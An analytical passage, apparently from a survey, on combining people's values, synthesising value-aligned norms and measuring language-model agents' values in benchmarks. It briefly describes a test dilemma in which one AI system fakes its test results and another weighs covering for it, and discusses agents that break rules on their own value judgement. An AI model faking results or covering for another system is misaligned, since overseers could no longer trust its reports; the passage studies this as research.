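Lera-Leri and colleagues' other example comes from Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality that consulted its residents about energy policy in 2020. Each participant divided 100 points among six options and explained their choices in writing. On average, they gave 29 points to having the municipality take the lead, 22 to residents generating their own energy, 15 to large-scale generation in a few places, 13 to energy storage, 9 to leaving it to the market and 5 to becoming a major supplier for the whole country.

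The points show what people wanted but not why. The designers of the consultation identified five values from the written reasons: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination. Siebert and colleagues then estimated each participant's ranking of these values. They started with a table of which values were relevant to which options and corrected it for each person. For example, if someone gave points to storage for the sake of cooperation but the table didn't link the two, the researchers added the link for that person.

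A value's score is the total number of points a person gave to the options linked to it. In a worked example, someone gives 30 points to municipal leadership, 40 to residents, 10 to the market and 20 to large-scale generation. With that person's corrected links, cost-effectiveness scores 100, nature 90, leadership and cooperation 80 each, and self-determination 70. If the person mentions cooperation but not leadership in their reasons, cooperation ranks above leadership.

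This method favours cost-effectiveness from the start, because the initial table links it to all six options. Everyone who uses all their points therefore begins with a score of 100 for it, and no other value can score higher. Only a person's written reasons can lower that score. If the group ranks cost-effectiveness highly, the table may be part of the reason.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues later used the estimates for 876 participants to compare p = 1 with p = ∞, measuring how close the group's value system was to each person's own. At p = 1, the group's system was very far from some people's own. At p = ∞, the outcomes for the links between values and options were much more equal, but most people did less well than under the team's own method, which allows several agreements.

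Changing p can also change the policy, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that only cost-effectiveness and self-determination matter, and that the three people from the earlier table weight self-determination at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Large-scale generation scores 10 for cost-effectiveness and 0 for self-determination, municipal leadership scores 6 for both, and generation by residents scores 2 for cost-effectiveness and 10 for self-determination.

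| Option | Person at 0.2 | Person at 0.3 | Person at 0.9 | Sum | Group at p = 1 | Group at p = 2 | Group at p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale generation | 8.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 16.0 | **7.0** | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Municipal leadership | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | **18.0** | 6.0 | **6.0** | 6.0 |
| Generation by residents | 3.6 | 4.4 | 9.2 | 17.2 | 4.4 | 5.7 | **6.4** |

Each p leads to a different policy, and the labels "utilitarian" and "egalitarian" are misleading. The utilitarian setting selects large-scale generation, which has the lowest sum of the three. The egalitarian setting selects generation by residents, which gives one person only 3.6, although municipal leadership would give everyone 6. This happens because the method minimises the distance between people's weights, and someone whose weights are far from the group's may still be happy with its decision.

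If the aim is the highest total satisfaction, p = 2, which averages the members' weights, is the right choice here. When everyone scores the options in the same way and combines the scores by a weighted sum, an option's score under the average weights equals the average of its scores for the members. The option that scores highest under the average weights therefore also has the highest total. A designer who wants to protect the worst-off person would do better to compare each member's scores for the options directly, as in the photo example, than to look for a fair set of weights.

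### Whether weights are comparable

All of these calculations treat a weight of 0.3 for one person as equal to a weight of 0.3 for another. But a weight depends on the scale of the scores it multiplies, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out. If they had used a unit of time half as large, each route's efficiency score would have doubled, and the same choices by the driver who took the motorway would have implied equal weights for efficiency and sustainability. She would then have seemed to care about both values equally, although she had not changed.

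Shared meanings make people's trade-offs comparable. If two drivers' weights apply to the same scores, different weights show that the drivers would give up different amounts of time to save the same amount of fuel. The weights don't show who cares more, because each person's weights add up to 1. Someone who would be heartbroken to see wind turbines on the horizon and someone who would slightly prefer not to see them may both give nature a weight of 0.5.

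Political equality is a good reason to give members equal influence. Elections work in much the same way, since everyone gets one vote however strongly they feel, and few people think that officials should measure feelings first. But this argument doesn't support the stronger claim that the result maximises welfare. In the Dutch case, Lera-Leri and colleagues use rankings, which avoids the need to ask how strongly people feel, but the distance formula still counts the gap between a person's first and second values as equal to the gap between their fourth and fifth.

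### Compromises that nobody holds

Combining what people mean by a value can produce stranger results than combining the weights they give to values. Lera-Leri and colleagues give the example of funerals, where they say people in Western cultures show respect by wearing black, while Asian cultures favour white. Suppose half of a group says that wearing black promotes respect as much as possible (+1) and the other half says that it demotes respect as much as possible (−1). The mean and the midpoint are both 0, which implies that wearing black makes no difference to respect, a view that nobody in the group holds.

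Combining rankings can also produce a verdict that most members reject. In the insulin dispute, Maya, Tom and Ruth ranked life, reparation and property, and each value came first once, second once and third once. The three values therefore tie at second place, whether the group uses the median, mean or midpoint. When the values are tied, every attack between arguments succeeds, so the group must reject the argument that Hal may take the insulin to save his life, even though Maya and Tom both accept it. Voting on each attack separately doesn't help, because each of the three attacks succeeds for two of the three people, so the group would reach the majority's verdict only by voting on the verdict itself.

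Sometimes a group needs a compromise that none of its members holds. In the invented energy example, nobody gives self-determination a weight of 0.47, and nobody ranks municipal leadership first. But municipal leadership is everyone's second choice, and each of the other options is somebody's last. The funeral result is worse because it misdescribes what people believe, and a host who relied on it would offend half the guests.

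Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues allow several agreements instead of forcing a single compromise. Each person's agent has a value system and a limit on how far it will move from it. Two agents connect if their value systems lie within both agents' limits, and connected agents gradually adjust towards one another. If they move too far apart, they disconnect. Each group of agents that remains connected ends up with a shared value system. The number of groups depends on the limits, so nobody has to set it in advance.

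With the tightest limits, the 876 Dutch participants formed 45 groups, many of them containing one person. Looser limits gave eight groups, then three, and finally one. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues thought eight was the best balance. With eight groups, the average distance between the weights of people in the same group was 0.08, compared with 0.25 for a single group. Some of this improvement comes from the method itself, because grouping similar people almost always brings them closer to their group's value system. The limits also came from the distances between participants' value systems, and nobody asked the participants how far they were willing to move.

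Each of the six policy options came first, or tied for first, in at least one of the eight groups. The two options that had received the fewest points, leaving it to the market and becoming a major supplier, were each the outright favourite of two groups. Either those four groups are small, or the estimated values are a poor guide to how people divided their points. The municipality would need to find out which before relying on the groups.

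It would also still need a policy. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that it could offer different policies in areas where one group has a large majority. That could work for residents who generate their own energy, but a town can't be both a major supplier to the whole country and a place with no large energy sites.

### What members can gain by misreporting

If people know how a group will combine their weights, they may have a reason to exaggerate. Take the three weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 again, and suppose that each person wants the group's weight to be as close as possible to their own:

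| Method | Everyone is honest | The person at 0.9 reports 1 | The person at 0.2 reports 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median (p = 1) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Mean (p = 2) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Midpoint (p = ∞) | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Exaggeration works with the mean and works even better with the midpoint, because the midpoint depends only on the two most extreme reports. The setting meant to protect the person furthest from the group therefore also rewards people for pretending to be that person. Exaggeration doesn't work with the median. The person at 0.2 can change the result only by reporting more than 0.3, and the person at 0.9 only by reporting less than 0.3, and either change would move the result further from what that person wants.

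This protection can disappear when there are several values. Suppose the mother in the household gives health, cost and pleasure weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the father 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the daughter 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The medians are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 0.8, so they are rescaled to about 0.38, 0.38 and 0.25 to add up to 1. If the mother instead reports 0.8, 0 and 0.2, the rescaled medians become about 0.43, 0.29 and 0.29. The total distance between her true weights and the result falls from 0.25 to 0.17, so she gains by lying about cost.

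People may also care more about the decision than about the weights. In the insulin dispute, Tom thinks that Hal was justified but must pay, and he ranks reparation first, property second and life third. If he swaps property and life in his report, life ends up above property in the group's ranking, whether the group uses the median, mean or midpoint position. The objection that the insulin belongs to Carla then no longer defeats Hal's justification. The group still doesn't make Hal pay, but it agrees with Tom that Hal was justified, which it didn't when Tom reported his ranking honestly.

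To misreport successfully, Tom has to know the arguments and how the others rank the values. That is plausible among three people who have been arguing all evening, but much less so among 876 residents. Each resident also has little effect on the median or the mean, though at p = ∞ one resident can still move the result a long way by taking an extreme position.

Learning values from behaviour discourages lying. A traveller who wanted the railway to think that she cared only about cost would have to keep taking slow, cheap trains. Neither study had this protection, because the Swiss travellers only said which trip they would choose and the Dutch residents gave up nothing when they divided their points.

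## Choosing shared rules by the values they serve

A town that has combined its residents' values still has to turn the result into rules. A household tired of arguing about dinner can also adopt a rule, such as "no takeaway above thirty pounds on a weeknight". The father, mother and daughter then have to agree only once, and the rule prevents many later disputes. They rely on their values both when they choose the rule, including the thirty-pound limit, and when one of them has a reason to break it, for example if the daughter passes her exams on a Tuesday.

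Norms also suit systems whose designers can't control the agents. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, point out that programming values into an agent requires access to its inner workings, which the host of a shared platform often lacks. For example, an online marketplace can change its fees and penalties even though it can't rewrite its traders' software.

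### A simulated society that pays tax

Montes and Sierra's method searches for the rules that best promote a value, and they illustrate it with a simulated society of 200 agents. Each agent starts with a random amount of wealth between 0 and 100. In every round, the program sorts the agents by wealth into five groups of 40, collects taxes, invests the money at a fixed return of 5 per cent and pays it all back. Ten of the agents always try to evade the tax. The search can adjust four rules:

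- the tax rate for each group, as a share of its members' wealth;
- the share of the fund that each group gets back, which its members divide equally;
- the chance of catching an evader in each round, up to 50 per cent;
- the fine that a caught evader pays on top of the tax, up to 100 per cent.

A caught evader never pays more than it owns.

Each value needs a formula that scores a state of the society from −1 (strongly opposes the value) to 1 (strongly promotes it). For equality, Montes and Sierra use

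1 − 2 × Gini index,

where the Gini index is the average gap in wealth between two agents, divided by twice the average wealth. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount. For fairness, which they take to mean that evaders should suffer for evading, the formula is

2 × (share of evaders in the poorest group) − 1.

The alignment of a set of rules N with a value v is then

Algn(N, v) = E[f(final state)],

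where f is the formula for v, and E is the average over many simulated histories. Montes and Sierra ran 500 histories of ten rounds for each set of rules they tested.

A genetic algorithm searches for good rules. It starts with 100 random sets of rules. To choose each parent, it picks two sets at random and keeps the better one, then it mixes pairs of parents to produce new sets. The five best sets pass unchanged into the next generation. The search stops when a set scores above 0.9, after 50 generations without improvement, or after 500 generations in total.

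Montes and Sierra ran four searches. Two each maximised one value, a third maximised the product of the two scores (with a minus sign if both were negative), and a fourth maximised the lower score. The table lists tax rates and shares of the fund from the poorest group to the richest.

| Rules tuned for | Tax rates (%) | Shares of the fund (%) | Chance of being caught | Fine | Equality score | Fairness score |
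|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 44% | 61% | **0.95** | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 45% | 56% | 0.60 | **0.93** |
| Product of the two | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 31% | 77% | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Lower of the two | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 | 45% | 85% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| No taxes or fines | 0 for all | None | 0% | 0% | 0.34 | −0.59 |

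The equality rules almost eliminate differences in wealth, cutting the Gini index from 0.33 to about 0.03. The fairness rules put about 96 per cent of evaders in the poorest group. Montes and Sierra attribute this mainly to high taxes on the upper groups, where undetected evaders accumulate, and to payments that favour the middle. The limit on payments probably matters too, because an evader caught in either of the two richest groups owes more than it has and so loses everything. It then falls into the poorest group, which gets only 2 per cent of the fund, and has little chance of leaving it.

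### Judging one value's rules by the other

The rules tuned for fairness do reasonably well on equality, scoring 0.60, but the rules tuned for equality score −0.28 on fairness. Montes and Sierra (2021) reported the same two results in an earlier paper, *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, and concluded that pursuing equality harms fairness, while pursuing fairness is somewhat aligned with equality.

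The bottom row of the table is evidence against the first half of this claim. Without any taxes, fairness scores −0.59, because about a fifth of the evaders are in the poorest fifth of the population by chance. The equality rules raise that share to 36 per cent, so they punish evaders poorly, but better than having no rules.

The cross-scores also apply only to these particular rules. Because the search stops once it passes 0.9, it found only one good set of equality rules. A different set might score as well on equality and much better on fairness. The third and fourth searches show that rules can do well on both values, but only by giving up some equality.

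Montes and Sierra also measure how much each rule contributes to fairness and equality, using the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages the improvement from adding a rule to every combination of the others. For fairness, redistribution, detection and fines contribute about equally (0.45, 0.46 and 0.42), and tax rates contribute 0.19. For equality, tax rates contribute 0.50 and redistribution only 0.03. They infer that wealth differences shrink when the society collects the taxes, before it pays the money back.

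This inference is probably wrong. A tax that takes the same percentage from everyone leaves the Gini index unchanged, and the equality rules are fairly close to such a tax. If everyone paid 27 per cent in the first round, the index would still be 0.33 after collection and would fall to about 0.24 only after an equal payout. Redistribution seems unimportant because Montes and Sierra "remove" that rule by replacing it with an equal split, which is nearly what the rule already does. A policymaker who relied on the Shapley values might abolish the payments that were reducing inequality.

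### Selecting norms from a list

A simulation requires a model of how people behave, which a town council may not have. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) starts instead from a list of candidate norms that someone has already rated, from −1 to 1, on how far each promotes or demotes each value. The method then selects the best combination that doesn't include two incompatible norms, two norms that do the same job, or a general norm along with a specific one it already covers. The method can also take account of a budget and of how many of the proposed norms the selection represents.

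The airport border example includes three norms. The first lets all passengers cross freely, the second requires everyone to register their passport, and the third requires everyone to fill in a form. Free crossing is incompatible with the other two, which are substitutes for each other, so the authority can adopt at most one of the three.

The two values are free movement and safety, and the society puts free movement first. Serramia and colleagues give each value a utility, which is a random number between 0 and 1 plus the utilities of the values ranked immediately below it. Suppose the lower-ranked value draws 0.4 and the higher-ranked one draws 0.6, so their utilities are 0.4 and 1.0. Free crossing fully promotes free movement and fully demotes safety, and the other two norms do the reverse:

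| Norm | Score if free movement comes first | Score if safety comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Free crossing | 1.0 − 0.4 = **0.6** | 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6 |
| Passport registration | 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6 | 1.0 − 0.4 = **0.6** |
| Form | 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6 | 1.0 − 0.4 = **0.6** |

The authority adopts free crossing. If the society put safety first, registration and the form would tie, and the authority could choose the cheaper one.

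The published example adds two narrower norms, requiring a form only from local passengers or only from visitors. Serramia and colleagues report that the best selection is free crossing plus one of these. By their scores, however, adding the form requirement lowers the total from 0.6 to 0, so free crossing alone is better. Their answer is right only if the calculation ignores demotion. The pair is also odd because free crossing is supposed to let everyone through without further action. Their list of conflicts doesn't mention the narrower norms.

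A more general problem is that the random numbers used to prevent ties also determine how two values rank when the authority has expressed no preference between them. And because the method adds up scores, many norms that serve a minor value can outweigh one that serves a major value. If free movement ranks first and the utilities are those above, three norms that each promoted only safety would total 1.2 and outscore a single norm that promoted only free movement. The team's later paper, *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (2020), addresses the same task.

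The method's main advantage is speed. In tests on the hardest kind of list, a standard solver typically needed about seven seconds or less for 1,000 norms and under four minutes for 5,000. Serramia and colleagues suggest using the method for public consultations such as the French site Parlement et Citoyens, which had collected 1,411 proposed articles of law by November 2017. No one could simulate that many proposals in detail. But someone would still have to score each one on every value, and those scores would largely determine the result.

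### Whether a formula can stand for a value

Osman and d'Inverno identify two weaknesses in methods for aligning norms with values. Many require people to define the values by hand, and many others reason about values without defining them. The tax society has the first weakness, because Montes and Sierra leave the formulas to the designer. The border example has the second, because "safety" there is only a label with scores attached.

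Even a familiar value can have several formulas. Osman lists the Gini index, the Palma ratio and the Theil index among many measures of income inequality. The Palma ratio divides the share of the richest tenth by the share of the poorest 40 per cent, and it can disagree with the Gini index, as in these two invented societies of ten people:

| Society | Wealth of its members | Gini index | Palma ratio |
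|---|---|---|---|
| A | Four have 10, five have 24, one has 40 | **0.24** | 1.00 |
| B | Four have 11, three have 12, three have 40 | 0.31 | **0.91** |

Lower numbers mean more equality on both measures. A is more equal by the Gini index because most of its members have similar amounts, while B is more equal by the Palma ratio because its poorest members have slightly more. A search for the rules that produce the most equality could therefore lead to either society, depending on which measure the designer chose.

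More seriously, the fairness formula measures where evaders end up but not why. A society with no taxes would get a perfect score if its ten evaders started out poorest. The formula also takes no account of honest agents, who always fill at least 30 of the 40 places in the poorest group, and the fairness rules give that group almost nothing from the fund. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that these rules impoverish law-abiding agents. They also acknowledge that under the equality rules some evaders end up far richer than honest agents, which they say offends our sense of a fair tax code, but the formula doesn't measure how rich those evaders are.

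Scoring only the final state also ignores how the society got there. Suppose one set of rules gives equality scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 over three rounds, and another gives 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. The first set has the higher final score, even though the second has the higher average. Montes and Sierra mention two alternatives, which are to average over all the states or to take the worst one. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) defines alignment over whole paths. In that paper, a 20 per cent income tax changes what happens each time someone receives a salary, and its alignment depends on whether the changed steps lead to states that people prefer.

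Some moral distinctions concern the act itself. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on trolley problems, has one norm for minimising harm to humans and another for avoiding personal harm to them. The second matters when an agent can save people either by pushing someone or by pulling a switch. A formula that only counted deaths would treat the two as equal if the same number died. A designer can still score states by recording in them how each person died, but then has to know in advance which details matter morally, which is most of what the formula was meant to express.

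Researchers could instead learn formulas from people's judgements. Osman describes work with the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona on four principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy, and justice. Doctors read descriptions of a patient, an action and its effect, and mark whether the action promotes, demotes or doesn't affect each principle. A program then searches for the formulas that best fit their answers. This would at least tie the formulas to doctors' own judgements, but it may hide disagreement among them. Tzeng and Dignum also warn that a concrete definition that works today may become outdated.

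Another option is to check expert labels against simulated outcomes. Osman reports a study in which experts judged whether policies were aporophobic, meaning that they expressed fear or rejection of the poor. In simulations, the aporophobic policies led to greater inequality. This agreement is reassuring, although a policy could insult poor people without making them poorer.

### When breaking a good rule pays

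In the tax society, the evaders always try to evade and the other 190 agents always pay. Montes and Sierra expect that the best rules would be different if the agents could choose whether to pay, and a short calculation supports this.

Suppose an agent in the richest group has 100 units under the fairness rules, cares only about its own wealth and looks one round ahead. If it pays, it loses 66 units. These would grow to 69.3 in the fund, but the agent would get back only about 0.16 units. If it evades, it has a 45 per cent chance of being caught and losing everything, so its expected loss is 45 units. Evading therefore leaves it about 21 units better off on average, even though the fairness rules punish evaders most effectively.

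A larger fine wouldn't change this, because the agent can't lose more than everything it has. The agent would be deterred only if its chance of being caught were above 66 per cent, and the simulation allows at most 50.

An agent that planned for all ten rounds would have a strong reason to pay under the fairness rules, because by the end about 96 per cent of evaders are in the poorest group, compared with about 16 per cent of honest agents. Under the equality rules, planning ahead would probably encourage evasion, since most evaders end up among the richest agents.

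The other remedy is to give the agent different values. If it considered evasion worse than losing 21 units, it would pay even when looking only one round ahead, much as guilt led players to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* treats values as inner motives for behaving well and norms as outer ones. A system is in equilibrium when its norms and its members' values fit each other. The fit doesn't last, because members come and go and their values change. The paper proposes restoring it by refining the norms or influencing the members' values.

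Influencing people's values is reasonable in some settings. Osman describes simulations for training firefighters that could bring new recruits closer to their department's values. The recruits have chosen the job and can leave. Influencing taxpayers' values is harder for a government to defend, because the government could bring norms and values into equilibrium by persuading people to accept a bad rule. A good fit between norms and values therefore doesn't show that the norms are good.

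### When an agent should break a rule

A driver who crosses a solid white line to get round a fallen tree seems to have a better reason for breaking a rule than a tax evader who does it for personal gain. *Norms and value based reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Modgil, 2017) addresses applications such as autonomous driving. Designers usually either make prohibited actions unavailable to an agent or give it rules it must follow. In *When and How to Violate Norms*, Bench-Capon and Modgil argue that neither approach is adequate, because an agent in an unexpected situation must be able to break a norm when that is appropriate. They propose that the agent reason about values to decide when to break a norm and how best to do so.

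Suppose a driverless car reaches the tree. Its values are safety, progress and predictability, since other drivers rely on everyone keeping to their own side of the line. The AATS+V, the model of states and joint actions described earlier, would label its options like this:

| Option | Safety | Progress | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the tree | = | − | = |
| Cross the line at once | − | + | − |
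| Stop, check that the road is clear, then cross slowly | = | + | − |
| Drive along the pavement | − | + | − |

If the car puts safety first, it rejects both crossing immediately and using the pavement. Three of the four options break a rule, but only one of those three endangers no one. This shows why it matters how an agent breaks a rule, as well as whether it does.

The car still has to choose between waiting and crossing carefully, and a strict ranking gives poor results either way. If progress ranks above predictability, the car will also cross the line to overtake a slow tractor whenever the road looks clear. If predictability ranks higher, it will wait until someone removes the tree. Weights work better here. If each minute of delay adds a penalty of 1 and crossing the line adds a penalty of 10, the car will cross to avoid an hour behind the tree but not to save five minutes behind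 the tractor.

A designer could instead write an exception for fallen trees. In *Norms and Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon and Modgil hold that norms emerge from reasoning about values, and they represent exceptions as arguments that attack other attacks. For example, the rule against crossing the white line attacks the argument for crossing, and the fact that the road is blocked attacks that attack.

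*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) settles conflicts by the order and scope of the norms, not by values. If someone tells an agent never to cross the line, and later tells it to cross when an ambulance needs to pass, the second instruction becomes an exception to the first. If the instructions come in the opposite order, the general ban cancels the earlier instruction about ambulances. This makes the agent easier to predict than one that weighs values, but somebody has to think of each exception and issue it after the general rule.

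Weighing values can deal with cases nobody foresaw, but it makes the rule less reliable for everyone else. Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Reasoning and Norms*, notes that the designer of an open system can't assume that all agents follow the same ethical code. One manufacturer's car might assign a penalty of 10 to crossing the line, and another's might assign 2. A driver coming the other way can't tell which car is approaching, and reasons like those Exanna's agents give would arrive too late to help.

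Montes and Sierra's method could help with this problem, because it also works with agents that decide for themselves whether to obey. A designer could simulate cars that use their own weights to decide when to break the rule, and look for road rules that still keep people safe.

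## Language-model agents: values in action and in debate

The designers of a driverless car can set the size of its penalty for crossing a white line. They have no such number to set for an agent that runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write more of it. Developers shape the model's values through training, and users shape them through written instructions called prompts, but nobody can look inside the model and read off how it ranks privacy against honesty. Researchers therefore have to measure that ranking, whereas the programmers of the meal robot could enter its ranking directly.

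Settling disputes changes in the same way when the agents are language models. A program that knows how two audiences rank their values can calculate which arguments both accept, but researchers have to let language models debate and observe the outcome.

*Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 200 publications and sorts the values that agents should follow into three levels: universal ethics (macro), the values of a nation, culture or industry (meso), and those of a particular organisation (micro). Higher levels constrain lower ones, much as the Jiminy adviser's priority rules put the law above the manufacturer. But the scheme leaves out the values of individuals, so it can't help a household whose three members live under the same laws and customs. It also describes the values agents should have, which may differ from those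 they do have.

### Scoring values from behaviour

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, May 2026) tests agents' values by giving them tasks to carry out, whereas most tests of a model's values use questions. The benchmark has 394 simulated settings in 16 fields. Each setting is a small program that holds data and gives the agent tools to look up, add, change or delete it. Each of the 4,335 tasks contains an unstated conflict between two values. Language models wrote the settings and tasks, and psychologists checked every one, repairing or rewriting those that fell short.

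Suppose an agent has to plan a household's meals for a week and can read the household's bank balance and the mother's medical notes. The instructions don't mention health or cost. A judge would look at whether the agent opens the notes, how it interprets them and what it orders.

Each task comes with two model solutions, one favouring each value. A language model turns the telling steps in these solutions into a scoring sheet, with separate items for the two values, and then uses the sheet to judge everything the agent did. Each item gets a score y of 0, 1 or 2 and has a weight w. The agent's adherence to a value in that task is

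R × Σwy / (2 × Σw),

where R is the top of the scale, apparently 10. If the meal planner scored 2, 1 and 0 on three health items with weights of 2, 1 and 1, its adherence to health would be 10 × 5/8, or 6.25.

To rank the values, Dong and colleagues treat each task as a contest that the value with the higher adherence wins. They give each value a strength, θ, so that the chance that value v beats value u is θᵥ / (θᵥ + θᵤ). A value with a strength of 3 would beat one with a strength of 1 three times in four.

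They tested 14 models. Seven are proprietary: GPT-5.4 and its Mini version, Grok 4.20, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Anyone can download the other seven, which are Qwen3.5 397B, Qwen3 30B, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.7, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The values come from 28 psychological inventories, four of which Dong and colleagues discuss in detail:

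| Inventory | Usually ranked high | Usually ranked low | An exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral foundations | Care or loyalty (first in 11 of 14 models) | Authority or purity (last in 10) | Grok 4.20 puts authority first |
| Schwartz's values | Security (top three in 10) | Benevolence, conformity, hedonism | Qwen3 30B puts hedonism first |
| HEXACO, a personality test | Conscientiousness (top three in 12) | Honesty-humility (bottom two in 13) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 puts honesty-humility second |
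| Life values | Family loyalty (top two in 10) | Privacy (bottom two in 13) | Llama 3.3 70B puts creativity first |

(Dong and colleagues say that privacy is in the bottom two for all 14 models, but their own table ranks it twelfth of 14 values for Claude Sonnet 4.6.)

They conclude that the models have much the same values because each model's average adherence across the five moral foundations falls between 5.94 and 6.27. This is weak evidence, because favouring one value in a conflict usually means neglecting the other. An agent that scored 8 for authority and 4 for care would have the same average as one with those scores reversed. For authority alone, adherence ranges from 2.09 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview to 7.80 for Grok 4.20.

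The rankings are better evidence of a shared pattern, but the pattern may partly come from the tasks, all of which Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrote. If its tasks made one value easier to act on than another, every model would tend to favour that value. Loyalty has the highest average of the moral foundations, at 8.01, and conscientiousness is highest in the personality test, at 7.19. An agent that just does the job carefully might score well on both. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote the scoring sheets and judged the results, and both it and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were among the models tested.

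The benchmark's 332 "value dimensions" also include some that are not values in Schwartz's sense. One inventory measures traits linked to personality disorders, such as rudeness and "cognitive problems", and a low score on cognitive problems doesn't show what an agent prioritizes. With so many dimensions, each has only about 26 tasks on average, so small differences between models could easily be due to chance.

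### The same model in different software

A language model needs other software, called a harness, to act as an agent. The harness gives the model instructions and tools, passes its decisions to the tools and returns the results. Dong and colleagues produced the rankings above with a basic harness called ReAct. They then ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 in three other harnesses: Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw.

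Changing the harness changed some priorities a great deal. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved from ReAct to OpenClaw, conformity rose from seventh to second in its ranking of Schwartz's values. Codex lowered GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness from 5.96 to 3.29 but raised Kimi K2.5's from 4.18 to 7.67, so a designer couldn't correct for a harness by subtracting the same amount from every model's score.

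Dong and colleagues also claim that changing the harness matters about as much as changing the model family, but their comparison doesn't support this. A model's score for a single value varied by more than 1 point across harnesses in 74 per cent of cases, and they compare this with gaps of 0.33 to 1.25 between model families. The family gaps are between averages over many values, which naturally vary less than scores for one value. On authority, Grok and Gemini differ by 5.71, which is more than any shift between harnesses that they highlight.

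They also tried to impose a new order on the five moral foundations, chosen to be as far as possible from each model's usual ranking. For GPT-5.4, the new order was care, authority, purity, loyalty and fairness. With a prompt, an average of 1.3 of the five values were in the right place across the three models, compared with one if the values were shuffled at random. With a "skill", a set of instructions built into the harness, the average was 3.7, and GPT-5.4 in Codex followed the whole order.

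This comparison favours skills, because Dong and colleagues count only the best of three harnesses for each model with skills, but used just one with the prompt. Skills also didn't help every model, since the figures imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had three values in the right place with either method. Still, a company that writes "put care first" in a prompt can't assume that its agent will do so.

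### What models say and what they choose

Dong and colleagues gave four models the same conflicts as multiple-choice questions and as tasks. They report that the models' priorities differed strikingly between the two formats, including for GPT-5.4. They also prove that two ways of measuring give the same value profile under every scoring rule exactly when they produce the same distribution of evidence. They call this theorem "Agent–LLM Value Non-Identity", but it holds for any two measurements and does not show that agents and LLMs differ. Experiments are needed to establish whether the evidence differs.

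Earlier experiments had found a gap between models' stated values and the actions they selected, without having the models carry out those actions. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) reported that this gap was substantial across six models and varied with the value, the culture and the topic. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, then measured how models rank 16 values taken from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published. They wrote 3,000 two-option dilemmas. In one, an AI system finds that another has been faking its test results, but reporting this would halt trials that are helping dying patients. Choosing to report the faking counts as a win for truthfulness over protection. Chiu and colleagues turned the wins and losses into a rating for each value using the Elo system from chess, in which beating a highly rated opponent earns more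 points.

They also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values mattered more. Privacy ranked fourteenth in both models' answers but first in their choices in the dilemmas. The correlation between the stated and revealed rankings was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. With only 16 values, correlations this weak are consistent with no relationship, so the models' answers were useless for predicting their choices, but the negative signs don't show that the two rankings tend to be opposed.

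In the same dilemmas, all the leading models ranked privacy first or second but disagreed about care. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked care in their top three, while GPT-4.1 ranked it tenth and Claude 3.7 Sonnet eleventh. When a pupil's essay contained a hidden plea for help about life at home and the instructions covered only grading, Gemini and DeepSeek told a human, but GPT-4.1 and Claude did not.

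Privacy ranks near the top in Chiu and colleagues' test and near the bottom in Dong and colleagues' Agent-ValueBench. The two tests used different models, and they probably also define privacy differently. Chiu and colleagues connect it with data protection and personal boundaries, whereas Agent-ValueBench takes it from an inventory of what people want from life. Anyone comparing two such tests has to check the definitions before concluding that a model's values have changed.

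A natural remedy for inconsistency is to have a model think before it replies. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested this in May with 4,941 requests for advice. For each, the model first said whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's ten values. It then wrote its advice twice, once immediately and once after reasoning in four steps. A separate judge, also made of language models, identified the values in the advice. In the table, which covers 500 of the requests, 1 would mean a perfect match between stated values and advice:

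| Model | Advice given at once | Advice after reasoning | Random stances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

Reasoning made the match slightly worse for three of the four models. With GPT-4o, values such as stimulation, power and achievement often appeared in the reasoning but not in the advice. Rakshit and colleagues suspect that training models to sound safe and socially acceptable filters these values out at the last step.

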